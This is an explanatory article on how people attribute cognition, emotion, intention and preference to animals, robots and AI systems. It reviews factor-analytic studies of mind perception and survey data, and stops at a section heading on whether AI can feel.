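# Cognition, emotion, intention and preference as grounds for attributing a mind

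## What does it mean to attribute a mind to something?

Mind attribution is the judgement that an entity has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Many psychologists call it mind perception. People make this judgement about each other all day without noticing. They hesitate and disagree more about animals, newborn babies, robots and computer programs. The judgement matters because people who want to know whether anyone may hurt or own a being often begin by asking whether it thinks, feels, acts on purpose or wants anything. Psychologists have gathered most of the evidence on how these questions are connected, and philosophers and lawyers have argued about which capacities should count.

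### Four capacities

A caged parrot's keeper might say that it remembers where she stores the seed, that the vacuum cleaner frightens it, that it is trying to open the latch, and that it would rather be outside. With each remark she attributes something different to the bird. Memory is part of cognition, which includes the capacities for perceiving, remembering, reasoning and planning. Fright falls under emotion, the capacity for felt states such as fear, joy and sadness. Trying to open the latch involves intention, the ability to act on purpose towards a goal. Wanting to be outside rather than in the cage is a preference, a term that here includes desires.

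The keeper may be right on all four counts, but nothing guarantees that the four go together. The parrot could prefer the garden and never touch the latch. A visitor could think it clever about latches and doubt that it feels anything. The psychologists Theriault and Young, in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, give a pair of contrasting cases: people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear, and they easily credit a baby with sensations while recognising how little it can plan. (Researchers call the capacities for thinking and doing "agency" and the capacities for feeling "experience".)

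Preference and emotion seem harder to separate, since getting what one wants usually feels good, and philosophers dispute whether a being can have preferences without any feelings. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher Chalmers points to neuroscientists who distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that separate brain systems produce them, so that each can occur without the other. He takes this further by imagining a "philosophical Vulcan", which consciously perceives, thinks and acts but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A Vulcan might still pursue the advance of science because it judges science important. Some philosophers reply that desire partly consists in feeling, such as satisfaction at getting what one wants, so on their account the Vulcan wants nothing.

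A being has an interest when events can be good or bad for it. A parrot has an interest in clean water whether or not it ever thinks about water. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that a being must be capable of suffering and enjoyment to have any interests, but Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, suggests that even a rainforest may have them.

A being can also have intentions and preferences without autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself, including whether to follow one's own desires or somebody else's instructions. The parrot at the latch acts on purpose and wants to get out, but its keeper can say so without supposing that it has ever considered whether getting out is worth wanting. Similarly, a person may describe a robot that fetches a cup on command as trying to reach the cup and still think that it has no say in whether to fetch it. The distinction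 matters morally in Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling*, which treats autonomy and having a welfare of one's own as separate grounds on which a being might matter.

Sentience is the capacity for felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them. It is broader than emotion because it includes pain and hunger as well as fear and joy. Chalmers notes that some writers use the word for consciousness of any kind, and others for responsiveness to stimuli, with or without consciousness. Two people who disagree about whether a snail is sentient may therefore be using the word in different senses.

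Feeling something does not require thinking about it. A parrot can be afraid without having the thought that it is afraid. The scientific debate over whether fish feel pain assumes this. According to Gough, biologists who believe that fish feel pain look for more than a reflex. They ask whether an injured fish changes its behaviour over the long term, whether it weighs relief against other things it wants, and whether it will give something up to reach a painkiller. They do not require the fish to be able to reflect on which things are likely to hurt. Levy (2024) also separates self-consciousness from feeling, allowing that a machine might be self-conscious in a functional sense, which depends only on how it is built, and treating whether it feels anything as a further question.

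### Having a mind and seeming to have one

Cognition, emotion, intention and preference are capacities that a being either has or lacks, but mind attribution happens in the observer and may not match the capacities the being has. In a 1944 demonstration that Theriault and Young describe, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described a large triangle that bullied others, a brave small triangle that rescued a circle, and finally a furious rampage. They didn't need to believe that triangles can feel anger to see the film this way. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain gave a more literal but very unusual description of the same film, mostly in terms of movement.

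Adults do something similar with doors, cars and coffee machines. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, argues that a person who curses a jammed door has no belief about the door's mental life. The person is briefly treating the door as someone who could cooperate but won't. On this view, anthropomorphism is a way of interacting with things, and the same person may treat the door as a mere object a minute later. Animals are a less clear-cut case because they do have cognitive abilities and at least basic emotions, and most have pain-like states. The parrot's keeper may exaggerate, but she is not simply projecting, and a visitor who saw the parrot as only a mechanism would also be mistaken.

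This makes attribution difficult to study by asking questions. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether the sun moves, and one six-year-old said that it follows people when they walk. Piaget would then ask which of two people it would follow if they walked in opposite directions. Airenti recounts that Piaget knew such questions led children to form explicit beliefs they had probably never held before. Similarly, an adult who ticks a box saying that a robot has feelings may be reporting a settled belief, forming one on the spot, or describing how the robot seems to her while believing that it has none.

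### Predicting a being and feeling for it

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, a common way of treating a thing as having a mind, and contrasts it with two other ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature and knowledge of what a thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as intended. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it would do if it were full of liquid helium would require the physical stance.

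When neither method is practical, one can treat the thing as a rational agent. One first works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. By default, one credits it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Next one works out what it ought to want, starting from a basic list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and adding whatever it believes will serve those ends. Then one predicts that it will do what best achieves its goals, given its beliefs. One assumes at first that the agent is perfectly rational, and revises this downward as needed. For example, the parrot wants to get out and has watched a hand lift the latch many times, so one predicts that it will eventually try the latch with its beak.

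Dennett observed that the intentional stance works on most mammals, on birds and fish, and even on clams. It also works on a chess computer, which will not take a knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked, which most people would call a figure of speech. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is no further fact about whether it has beliefs. In a more cautious passage, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he said that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts. The cautious version is enough for the study of attribution, and Theriault and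 Young adopt something like it when they describe the stance as treating an entity as though it had a mind.

People seem to adopt the intentional stance when they badly want to know what will happen next. In a study by Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010), which Theriault and Young review, participants watched videos of a robot doing something such as clearing dishes from a table. The video paused, and the participants saw two possible endings. The experimenters paid some participants for correct predictions, and these participants later credited the robot with more of a mind than those who only watched. The ratings covered consciousness and emotions as well as intentions and desires, so the study does not isolate the intentional stance from a more general tendency to humanise.

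The intentional stance can also mislead. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, had earlier used the design stance to beat IBM's computer Deep Blue, choosing rare openings because he knew that it relied on an archive of past games. In the first game of their 1997 match, the machine gave up a rook in a way that he could not explain from what he knew about it, and in the next game he accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose its moves. In fact, a bug had made the program choose the rook move at random when it failed to select one. Theriault and Young, who take the story from the writer Nate Silver, suggest that Kasparov had begun to look for a mind behind the move.

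People can attribute plans and desires to a chess computer without caring what happens to it. Theriault and Young remark that a player who had spent the whole afternoon crediting the computer with plans could, once bored, take it apart and make a toaster from it without qualms. The player says the machine wants to keep its rook because this helps him predict its next move, and the prediction doesn't depend on whether losing the rook would be bad for the machine. Even "absence of pain", which Dennett lists among the basic desires, can serve simply as a premise for predicting what a creature will avoid.

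Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack concluded in 2006 that Dennett's list of stances was incomplete, and they added a phenomenal stance, which means regarding a being as a subject of felt experience. In Gough's account of their view, the observer must both attribute mental states to the being and have some felt appreciation of what those states are like, driven by an instinctive empathy that comes with bodily arousal. The keeper takes the intentional stance when she works out that the parrot will go for the latch, and the phenomenal stance when its panic at the vacuum cleaner upsets her.

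Robbins and Jack drew part of their evidence from clinical conditions. They argued that psychopathy leaves people able to work out what others think and want but weakens their capacity to share what others feel, and that autism shows the reverse pattern. Theriault and Young report that the claim about autism is controversial, partly because autistic people differ so much from one another. Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff observe in *The genuine problem of consciousness* that people readily say a computer "is trying to print" while knowing it is a mechanism, but find it much harder to see the same thing as both a mechanism and something that feels.

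Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, objects that defenders of the phenomenal stance conflate conscious states with emotional ones, although some conscious states involve no emotion. Seeing a grey wall is an experience, for example, but few people would feel sorry for a creature because it could see grey walls. He also reports experiments in which attributing certain conscious states to a being made people see it as less capable of being wronged. He proposes replacing the phenomenal stance with an "affective stance", in which people attribute emotions, moods and similar states. His criticism preserves the contrast with Dennett but narrows the kind of experience that arouses concern.

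### Who can be wronged

A being has moral standing, which many philosophers call moral status, if it matters morally to some degree for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. On many accounts, this means that one can wrong the being itself. Suppose a thief poisons a keeper's parrot. He wrongs the keeper, who loses her companion. If the parrot has moral standing, he also wrongs the parrot, and would have done so even if nobody had owned or missed it. Some philosophers deny that the parrot itself is wronged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* groups their views as "indirect theories", on which animals deserve concern only through some suitable relation to human beings. Immanuel Kant, for example, warned that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to people.

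A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, and a moral agent is one that can do wrong and answer for it. Behdadi's *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency* describes a moral agent as a being that takes part in the practices by which people hold each other responsible. Most adults are both patients and agents. On the usual view, a baby is a patient but not an agent, and so is a parrot, since nobody seriously blames it for biting. Dennett noticed the same split in how people treat a man they have declared insane. They stop holding him accountable but still treat him, in most respects, as a person.

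### Harming and owning

Two different practical judgements follow from this. A protection judgement is a judgement that harming a being is wrong, or that someone should prevent the harm. The strongest protection, which philosophers generally reserve for beings with full moral status, rules out killing one such being even to save several others. Most people also think it wrong to damage a neighbour's vase, without thinking that the vase itself has any moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against inferring a being's moral status from the wrongness of an act. A study participant who says it would be wrong to smash a robot may be concerned about the robot, its owner, or the character of someone who smashes things.

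An ownership judgement is about whether a being is, can be or may be somebody's property. Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of powers to use a thing, keep others from using it, sell it or give it away, and sometimes destroy it. An owner can have some of these powers without the others. The owner of a historic house can live in it and sell it but may need permission to pull it down, and in many countries the owner of a parrot can sell the bird but commits an offence by torturing it. Many people believe that an animal feels and must not be hurt, but that someone may still buy it.

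"Ownership" also covers three questions that are easy to confuse: whether anyone owns a being, whether anyone can own it, and whether it is acceptable for anyone to own it. The first is about present fact. A parrot in a pet shop has an owner, while a parrot in the forest may not. The second is about whether the being is the kind of thing that can be property. The forest parrot may well be, since in some places a trapper could lawfully catch and sell it. Someone can answer yes to both of these questions and no to the third. Before the American Civil War, courts in the Southern states enforced property rights in human beings. An abolitionist could correctly say that one man legally owned another and still hold that no one could acceptably do so. Some abolitionists went further and denied that a person could ever truly be property, whatever the courts enforced.

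The English word "can" makes the last two questions easy to confuse. If a study asks participants whether someone can own a robot that feels pain, one may take the question to be about the law, another about what sort of thing a robot is, and a third about right and wrong. All three might answer no, but only the third would be making a moral objection.

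## How do people group mental capacities?

The parrot's keeper mentioned memory, fright, trying and wanting in separate remarks, but she may not think of them as separate capacities. Perhaps anyone who believes the bird can feel fear also assumes it has desires. Psychologists look for such groupings by asking many people which capacities various beings have, then working out which ones people tend to attribute together. Published answers range from one group to five.

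### From ratings to dimensions

The usual method is factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. Suppose people rate three beings on four capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable), and their average ratings are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Hunger | Fear | Planning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
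| Woman | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The hunger and fear columns rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Planning and memory also correlate at 0.98. Hunger and planning correlate at only −0.33, so a being's hunger score predicts its planning score poorly. A researcher could therefore replace the four columns with two, one for feeling and one for thinking, and lose very little information.

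Each of the new columns is a dimension, or factor. A capacity's loading on a dimension, which normally lies between −1 and 1, shows how closely the capacity follows it. A dimension's variance explained is the share of all the differences in the ratings that it accounts for. Researchers usually "rotate" the dimensions, which means redrawing them so that each capacity loads strongly on as few as possible. Rotation leaves the total variance explained unchanged but divides it differently among the dimensions. Finally, the researchers name each dimension according to what they judge the capacities with the highest loadings to have in common.

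### Experience and agency

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, used this method to arrive at the division between experience and agency that most later researchers adopted. They chose 13 characters: a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, the respondent, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling. Each online survey asked about either one of 18 capacities or a personal judgement, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. In the fear survey, respondents compared every pair of characters and marked on a five-point scale which was more capable of feeling afraid. Respondents completed 2,399 surveys in total.

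The researchers averaged the answers, giving each character one score per capacity, and found two dimensions in the resulting table. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Calculated from the published loadings, which are from after rotation, each dimension accounts for about 48 per cent of the variance. The figures of 88 per cent for experience and 8 per cent for agency, which make agency look minor, seem to describe the dimensions before rotation.

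Some capacities loaded mainly on one factor. Hunger loaded at 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control showed nearly the reverse pattern. Others loaded about equally on both, such as consciousness, at 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency.

Emotion and cognition separate fairly well in these results. Fear and rage fell under experience, while memory, planning and thought fell under agency. Emotion recognition also fell under agency, but the survey defined it as understanding how others feel, which a being might do without feeling anything. Preference appears only as desire, which loaded at 0.76 on experience and 0.64 on agency. The survey described desire as "longing or hoping for things", which may have made it seem more like a feeling. The survey had no item directly about intention. The closest was planning, described as making plans and working towards a goal.

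### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman argued in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017) that Gray and colleagues had measured how people rank beings, not how they divide up the mind. A respondent who compares beings only on joy never has to consider whether joy is related to pain. They therefore had each participant rate one being, or in one study two, on 40 capacities. In the first study, 405 American adults rated either a beetle or a robot, two cases on which the researchers expected people to disagree. Another 406 people repeated the study, 400 rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and 431 each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to a human adult. Weisman told Inverse that the aim was to see what else people think robots can do when they say that a robot can feel happy.

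All four studies produced three groups of capacities, which Weisman and colleagues named body, heart and mind. The body group included hunger, pain, tiredness, fear and pleasure. The heart group combined embarrassment, pride and guilt with self-restraint and telling right from wrong. The mind group combined remembering and communicating with seeing and hearing. Each group therefore mixed capacities that Gray and colleagues would have divided between experience and agency.

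Wants and purposes fell into unexpected groups. In the first study, "having desires" (0.70) and "having free will" (0.71) loaded on body, along with hunger and pain, while "working toward a goal" and "making choices" went with mind. "Having intentions" loaded highest on body, at 0.54, but in the study with 21 entities it loaded almost evenly on all three factors. Participants separated free will from choice, though the two seem like the same topic. Weisman and colleagues suspect that ordinary people take "free will" to mean the ability to start moving without an outside cause, which a beetle plainly has, while academics take it to mean rational self-determination.

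Before these four studies, they had repeated Gray and colleagues' task with the original 18 capacities and 248 participants, and found the same two dimensions. Afterwards, to find out why their own result differed, they had 549 participants compare the 13 characters on all 40 capacities, and again found recognisable versions of the two dimensions. The longer list of capacities therefore had not produced the division into body, heart and mind. The table below shows the results for some of the 40 capacities in both tasks.

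| Capacity | Participants compare 13 beings | Participants rate one or two beings |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing pain | experience | body |
| Having desires | experience | body |
| Having free will | agency | body |
| Having intentions | agency | spread over all three |
| Working toward a goal | agency | mind |
| Making choices | agency | mind |
| Remembering things | agency | mind |
| Experiencing guilt | agency | heart |
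| Exercising self-restraint | agency | heart |

Desire was grouped with pain in both tasks. Intentions, goals, choices and free will were all grouped under agency when people compared beings, but no longer formed a single group when people concentrated on one or two.

### Three dimensions, five, or one

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, using a different set of capacities and agents. The analysis in his first study covered 148 students, who each rated one of 16 agents, such as a rabbit, a robot, a city council or a large company, on 28 capacities. The second study had 415 participants and used 54 capacities, with an adult, a two-year-old, a cat and a home care robot as the agents. He called the dimensions affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction. They correspond roughly to body, heart and mind, but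 Malle objected to those names, pointing out that nearly half of the strongest "body" items are basic emotions such as fear and anger.

In Malle's first study, choosing, deliberating and planning fell under moral and mental regulation, with shame, values and obligations. In the second, setting goals joined this group. Remembering and knowing fell under reality interaction, with perceiving and communicating. Planning and memory were therefore in different groups, though this field usually counts both as cognition. For his final study, Malle placed items on basic motivation among the affect items, with hunger and fear.

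That study also produced the highest count of dimensions. When 304 people judged which capacities an adult, a child or a robot has, Malle again found three dimensions, but the answers of another 159 people, who said which capacities they would *like* a robot to have, formed five. Affect split into negative feelings, such as anger and pain, and positive, social ones, such as gratitude. Moral capacities also separated from social understanding. Many people who would welcome a grateful robot don't want an angry one, so their preferences separate two kinds of feeling that they otherwise attribute or deny together.

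At the other extreme, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, concluded that people perceive minds along only one dimension, from no mind to a highly developed one. They suspected that earlier researchers had used too few entities, so they asked 270 Australian students across four studies to rate at least 40 entities each. These included a murderer, a person with dementia, a whale, a cockroach, a rock, a cyclone, Google, God and the United Nations. A single dimension explained between 80 and 85 per cent of the variance. They also applied nine statistical rules for deciding how many dimensions to keep, each on 500 resampled versions of the data. All nine rules indicated one dimension in two of the studies, and eight of the nine did in the other two.

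Tzelios and colleagues used only six to nine capacities per study to keep the sessions short. Three of the studies included desire, but no study included intentions, goals or free will, so the results cannot show whether people separate wanting something from acting on purpose to get it. The researchers acknowledged that more capacities might change the structure.

### Why the answers differ

The choice of entities explains part of the disagreement. If we add a rock and a chair to the invented table above and give both zero for everything, the correlation between hunger and planning goes from −0.33 to 0.35, even though the other ratings stay the same. The two objects lack both capacities and the woman has both, so a general contrast between things with minds and things without them starts to dominate. Something similar happened in *Varieties of experience* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2016),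 where the first dimension before rotation explained 46 per cent of the variance when people rated a beetle or a robot, and 63 per cent when the list ran from staplers to human adults. Weisman and colleagues still found three dimensions in the longer list, however, so adding objects does not always reduce the structure to one.

The small number of characters in the original study would also tend to limit how many dimensions it found. Weisman and colleagues pointed out that Gray and colleagues analysed a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities, although statisticians recommend many more observations than variables. They would not expect such a table to yield much more than one dimension.

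Gray and colleagues and Tzelios and colleagues are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest. Their first dimensions explain similar shares of the variance (88 per cent and 80 to 85 per cent, respectively), so the dispute is about whether to count the small second one. In an earlier conference abstract, *Expanding the Mind Club*, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau forced their data into two dimensions and got something roughly like agency and experience. They rejected the second dimension partly because it explained less variance than a single capacity would. But the result of this test depends on the number of capacities. Gray and colleagues' second dimension explained 8 per cent of the variance in 18 capacities, which is about as much variance as one and a half capacities would account for. With only six capacities, the same 8 per cent would equal about half a capacity and fail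 the test.

The choice of items also matters because an analysis can only group the capacities that researchers include. Gray and colleagues had no items on seeing or hearing. Weisman and colleagues, and Malle, added some, and when people rated beings one at a time, seeing and hearing formed a new group with memory.

The largest difference between the studies is probably whether the analysis includes disagreements between respondents. Ratings can vary because respondents see beings as different (nearly everyone thinks that a dog feels more than a robot) or because they disagree about the same being (some think that a beetle feels pain and others don't). Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings across respondents before their analysis, which left only the differences between characters. Tzelios and colleagues did the same, which may be why it made no difference to their result whether students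 rated one entity at a time or one capacity at a time. Weisman and colleagues did not average. Their first two studies involved only a beetle and a robot, and the contrast between two beings can produce only one dimension, so the other dimensions must have come from disagreements among the participants.

*A question of perspective* (2025) tested this explanation by separating differences between beings from differences between raters in the same ratings. In two samples, of 157 and 150 people, the differences between beings gave two dimensions resembling agency and experience, and the differences between raters gave three resembling body, heart and mind. If this holds up in larger samples, agency and experience would describe how most people agree a robot differs from a dog, while body, heart and mind would describe which capacities tend to go together when one person attributes more to a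 beetle than another person does. The result doesn't settle whether a single dimension would be enough for a list that includes rocks and cyclones.

### Other cultures and AI systems

Most of the participants in these studies were American or Australian, and the three-part scheme seems to fit people elsewhere less well. Tzelios and colleagues note that when Weisman and others asked about 23 capacities in several countries in 2021, body, heart and mind fitted the American samples better than the others. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara (2019) compared North Americans with Fijians and found substantially weaker links between capacities in the Fijian answers. They could not tell whether the Fijians saw the capacities as less connected or were less used to questionnaires with rating scales.

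People in different countries seem to agree about how minds develop. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow* describes a study in which participants in all six countries expected perceptual abilities to emerge early in life and reflective and evaluative ones later. The study also found two dimensions, but they divide capacities by when a child acquires them, and the distinction between seeing and judging differs from the one between feeling and doing.

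Researchers who study AI systems mostly use agency and experience. Haresamudram (2025), in *Mind and Body*, is one of the few to have tested this structure on such systems, using 18 capacities and 12 characters, nine of them chatbots, voice assistants and robots. Haresamudram found two factors, one for task-oriented processes and one for "affective-reflective" ones. The second name suggests that people grouped reflection with feeling, whereas in Gray and colleagues' results thought was tied very slightly more to agency than to experience. People who use AI systems could plausibly separate completing a task from reflecting on it, but one study with 12 characters is weak evidence.

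Others have adopted the two dimensions because they are useful. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) lists rival schemes with one, three and five dimensions but keeps two, partly because they affect outcomes such as people's willingness to interact with a robot. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, also took their scales from Gray and colleagues, without testing whether the items still formed two groups. They had members of the public talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes. People who had credited AI with more agency beforehand were more likely to think the companion could inspire or better them, while those who had credited it with more experience were more likely to think it could be in step with them. A single scale from no mind to full mind would have hidden that difference. *Perceived AGI* (2026) calls the number of dimensions "genuinely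 unsettled".

### Which of the four capacities people keep apart

Cognition and emotion are the easiest to tell apart in these results, but raters split each of them across groups. They often group fear with hunger and pain, but guilt and pride with self-restraint and knowing right from wrong. Similarly, they may group memory with seeing and hearing, and planning with moral capacities. Someone who says that a crab can feel afraid is therefore probably not committed to saying that it can feel guilty.

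Preference has the least support as a separate group. Desire was grouped with pain and fear in Gray and colleagues' study and in both of Weisman and colleagues' tasks. Malle describes an older analysis by Nick Haslam and colleagues (2008) that grouped desires with emotions, and thoughts with intentions. But the items in these studies concern "desire", a word that suggests longing. None of them covers merely preferring one outcome to another, which one might attribute to a chess computer without implying any longing.

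Intention is harder to place. In a 2006 study that Malle reviews, Kozak, Marsh and Wegner used ten items and found three dimensions, which they named emotion, intention and cognition. Doing things on purpose, planning and having goals formed a group separate from memory and thought. This result is the closest match to the four-part list and lacks only preference. In Gray and colleagues' results, however, planning and memory both fell under agency, and Weisman and colleagues' participants spread "having intentions" over all three of their groups. Autonomy is also hard to place, since free will, making choices and deliberating fell into three different groups depending on the wording and the study.

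People can still distinguish the capacities they group together. Nobody who filled in the invented table would think that hunger is the same as fear. The two correlate almost perfectly only because the beings on the list tend to have both or neither. One way to test whether people see two capacities as separable is to describe a being that has only one of them. Weisman and colleagues did this in 2015, telling adults and young children that an unknown entity could have good or bad feelings, or that it could perceive its surroundings. Neither group strongly inferred one capacity from the other. The equivalent test for preference would need a being that wants things but feels nothing, like the Vulcan that Chalmers imagined.

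## Which capacities do people grant to animals, robots and AI systems?

The usual summary of the research is that people credit animals with feeling more readily than with reasoning, and that the reverse is true for machines. Recent surveys mostly support this. However, few people credit current AI systems with self-awareness or free will, even though psychologists usually count these as thinking and doing rather than feeling.

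### Belief in animal mind

Researchers who study attitudes to animals use the term "belief in animal mind" for how far a person thinks that animals are aware, can think and can feel. Several have measured it with four questions devised by the psychologist Hills. In the version that Higgs, Bipin and Cassaday (2020) used in *Man's best friends*, 317 people considered 12 kinds of animal, from chimpanzees to fish. On a seven-point scale, they rated how far they agreed that each kind:

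- is unaware of what is happening to it
- can experience a range of feelings and emotions, such as pain, fear, contentment and maternal affection
- can think to some extent, solve problems and make decisions
- is more like a computer program, responding mechanically to instinct without awareness.

Agreement with the first and last statements lowers the score. Two of the four statements concern awareness, one concerns feeling and one concerns thinking, so a single total cannot show whether someone believes that a pigeon feels more than it reasons. The statement about feeling also combines very different states, so someone who believes that fish feel pain but have no affection for their young would find it hard to answer.

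In *Animal Images Database*, Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019) showed 509 Portuguese internet users 12 animal photographs each, drawn at random from a set of 120. Participants rated separately how far each animal could feel sensations "such as pleasure and pain" and how far it had cognitive capacities such as thought, imagination and memory, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very capable). The average ratings for eight of the 12 categories were as follows.

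| Kind of animal | Capacity to feel | Capacity to think |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 5.83 | 5.26 |
| Birds | 5.26 | 4.37 |
| Reptiles | 4.86 | 4.16 |
| Octopuses, squid and their relatives | 4.49 | 3.78 |
| Fish | 4.41 | 3.46 |
| Amphibians | 4.17 | 3.08 |
| Insects | 3.85 | 2.95 |
| Mussels, clams and other bivalves | 2.85 | 2.17 |

The other four categories (crabs and shrimps, spiders and scorpions, snails, and worms and leeches) scored between amphibians and bivalves for feeling. Feeling scored higher than thinking in all 12 categories, by between about half a point and one point. But the thinking question is more demanding, because its examples include imagination, whereas an animal needs only pain or pleasure to count as feeling. The order might well reverse if people were asked whether a bird can remember where it hid its food and whether it can feel guilty.

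Ratings depended more on the kind of animal than on the kind of capacity. Participants rated mammals higher for thinking than they rated fish for feeling, and people who rated one capacity highly tended to rate the other highly too (a correlation of 0.66). Higgs and colleagues note that people tend to rank animal minds on a *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, with the animals closest to humans at the top.

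A species' reputation can raise its place in people's rankings of animal consciousness. In *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* (2025), respondents placed the raven and the octopus higher than their biological groups would suggest, and the honeybee above the tree frog and the salmon. Ravens belong to the same order of birds as house sparrows, but scientists and the media have made them famous for intelligence.

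People who study animals professionally often ascribe emotions to them, even to fish and insects. *Animal emotions and consciousness*, a 2024 survey of animal behaviour researchers, found that 98 per cent ascribed emotions to most or all non-human primates, 89 per cent to most or all other mammals, 78 per cent to birds, 72 per cent to octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and 53 per cent to fish. For insects, 67 per cent ascribed emotions to at least some species. This figure is higher than the one for fish only because it uses the lower threshold of "some" species rather than "most".

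The same researchers were less willing to ascribe consciousness, with 73 per cent doing so for most or all mammals other than primates and 61 per cent for birds. Some of them apparently believe that an animal can have emotions without being conscious. This makes sense if they took emotions to be responses that shape behaviour, as the survey presented them, rather than felt states. So even if most of them say that fish have emotions, most may not believe that fish feel afraid.

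Asking people how certain they are gives different figures again. In *Exploring Compassion towards Laboratory Animals* (2023), biomedical students in the UK and China said how sure they were that various beings are conscious. Sixty-one per cent were certain or fairly sure about rats, 32 per cent about fruit flies, 73 per cent about other humans and 86 per cent about themselves. Presumably few of the remaining 14 per cent doubted that they had experiences. They may have been unsure what "conscious" meant, and if so, the same confusion probably affected the figures for rats and flies.

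### Pets and familiarity

Pet owners credit animals in general with slightly more mind than other people do. In Possidónio and colleagues' sample, current owners gave average ratings of 4.86 for feeling and 4.08 for thinking, against 4.51 and 3.67 among people without a pet. People who had a pet in childhood also gave higher ratings for thinking, but the difference for feeling was not statistically significant. Familiarity with an animal correlated modestly with ratings for feeling (0.31) and thinking (0.22), while cuteness correlated more strongly with both (0.45 and 0.48).

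People who already think that animals have rich inner lives may be more likely to get a pet, so these figures cannot show that living with one changes anyone's beliefs. Airenti reviews studies that suggest the relationship itself matters. Owners of birds, rabbits and rodents attributed more emotions to those species than other people did. In another study, owners credited their own animals, but not other people's, with advanced abilities and emotions, and attachment predicted attributions better than ownership alone. Most participants in one study granted dogs secondary emotions (more complex ones such as jealousy), but only a few granted them to cows. Airenti concludes that people form the relationship first and the belief afterwards.

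This would help explain why a parrot's keeper and a visitor can watch the same bird and disagree about its mind. The keeper has more evidence because she sees the bird every day, but she also has more reason to want it to love her back.

### AI systems, capacity by capacity

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison for AI systems in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults, recruited to represent the population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They described eight capacities and asked for the earliest year in which an AI system was more than 50 per cent likely to have each one. The options were 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, and never. The table gives the percentages who chose 2024 ("now") and "never".

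| Capacity, as described to respondents | Public: now | Public: never | AI researchers: now | AI researchers: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: achieving goals in a wide variety of environments | 59 | 6 | 40 | 1 |
| Perception and awareness of the world | 25 | 18 | 41 | 2 |
| Subjective experience: experiences that feel like something from a single point of view | 18 | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| Motivation and action: having and acting on desires, preferences and similar states | 14 | 27 | 26 | 6 |
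| Self-awareness as an individual | 11 | 31 | 8 | 14 |
| Free will: forming intentions and freely making decisions | 10 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Valenced experience: positive states such as pleasure, or negative ones such as pain | 6 | 47 | 11 | 21 |
| Emotions | 5 | 52 | 6 | 26 |

Most of the public already credited AI with intelligence, and about half thought it would never have emotions. Preference came in between. Nearly three times as many people granted AI motivation as granted it emotions, and about half as many ruled out motivation for ever as ruled out emotions. This gap is larger than the studies that grouped desire with pain and fear would suggest. People may find it easier to imagine wanting without feeling in a machine than in an animal. The wording could also explain the gap, since "motivation and action" covers acting as well as wanting, and respondents might have been thinking of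 a program that pursues a target.

Intention is hard to isolate in these results because the description of free will combines it with autonomy. Someone who believed that an AI system forms intentions but cannot freely choose among them would have had no obvious way to answer.

The two groups' views of what AI could already do differed most on ordinary functions. The AI researchers were more likely than the public to say it had perception and motivation, and less likely to say it had intelligence. Views of what AI would never have differed most on feelings. About half of the public ruled out emotions, and nearly as many ruled out pleasure and pain, roughly twice the shares among the researchers. Only about 6 per cent of the invited researchers took part, so their answers may not be typical of the field. Both groups were judging the AI systems of May 2024, and later systems can do much more.

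### How many people think AI can feel?

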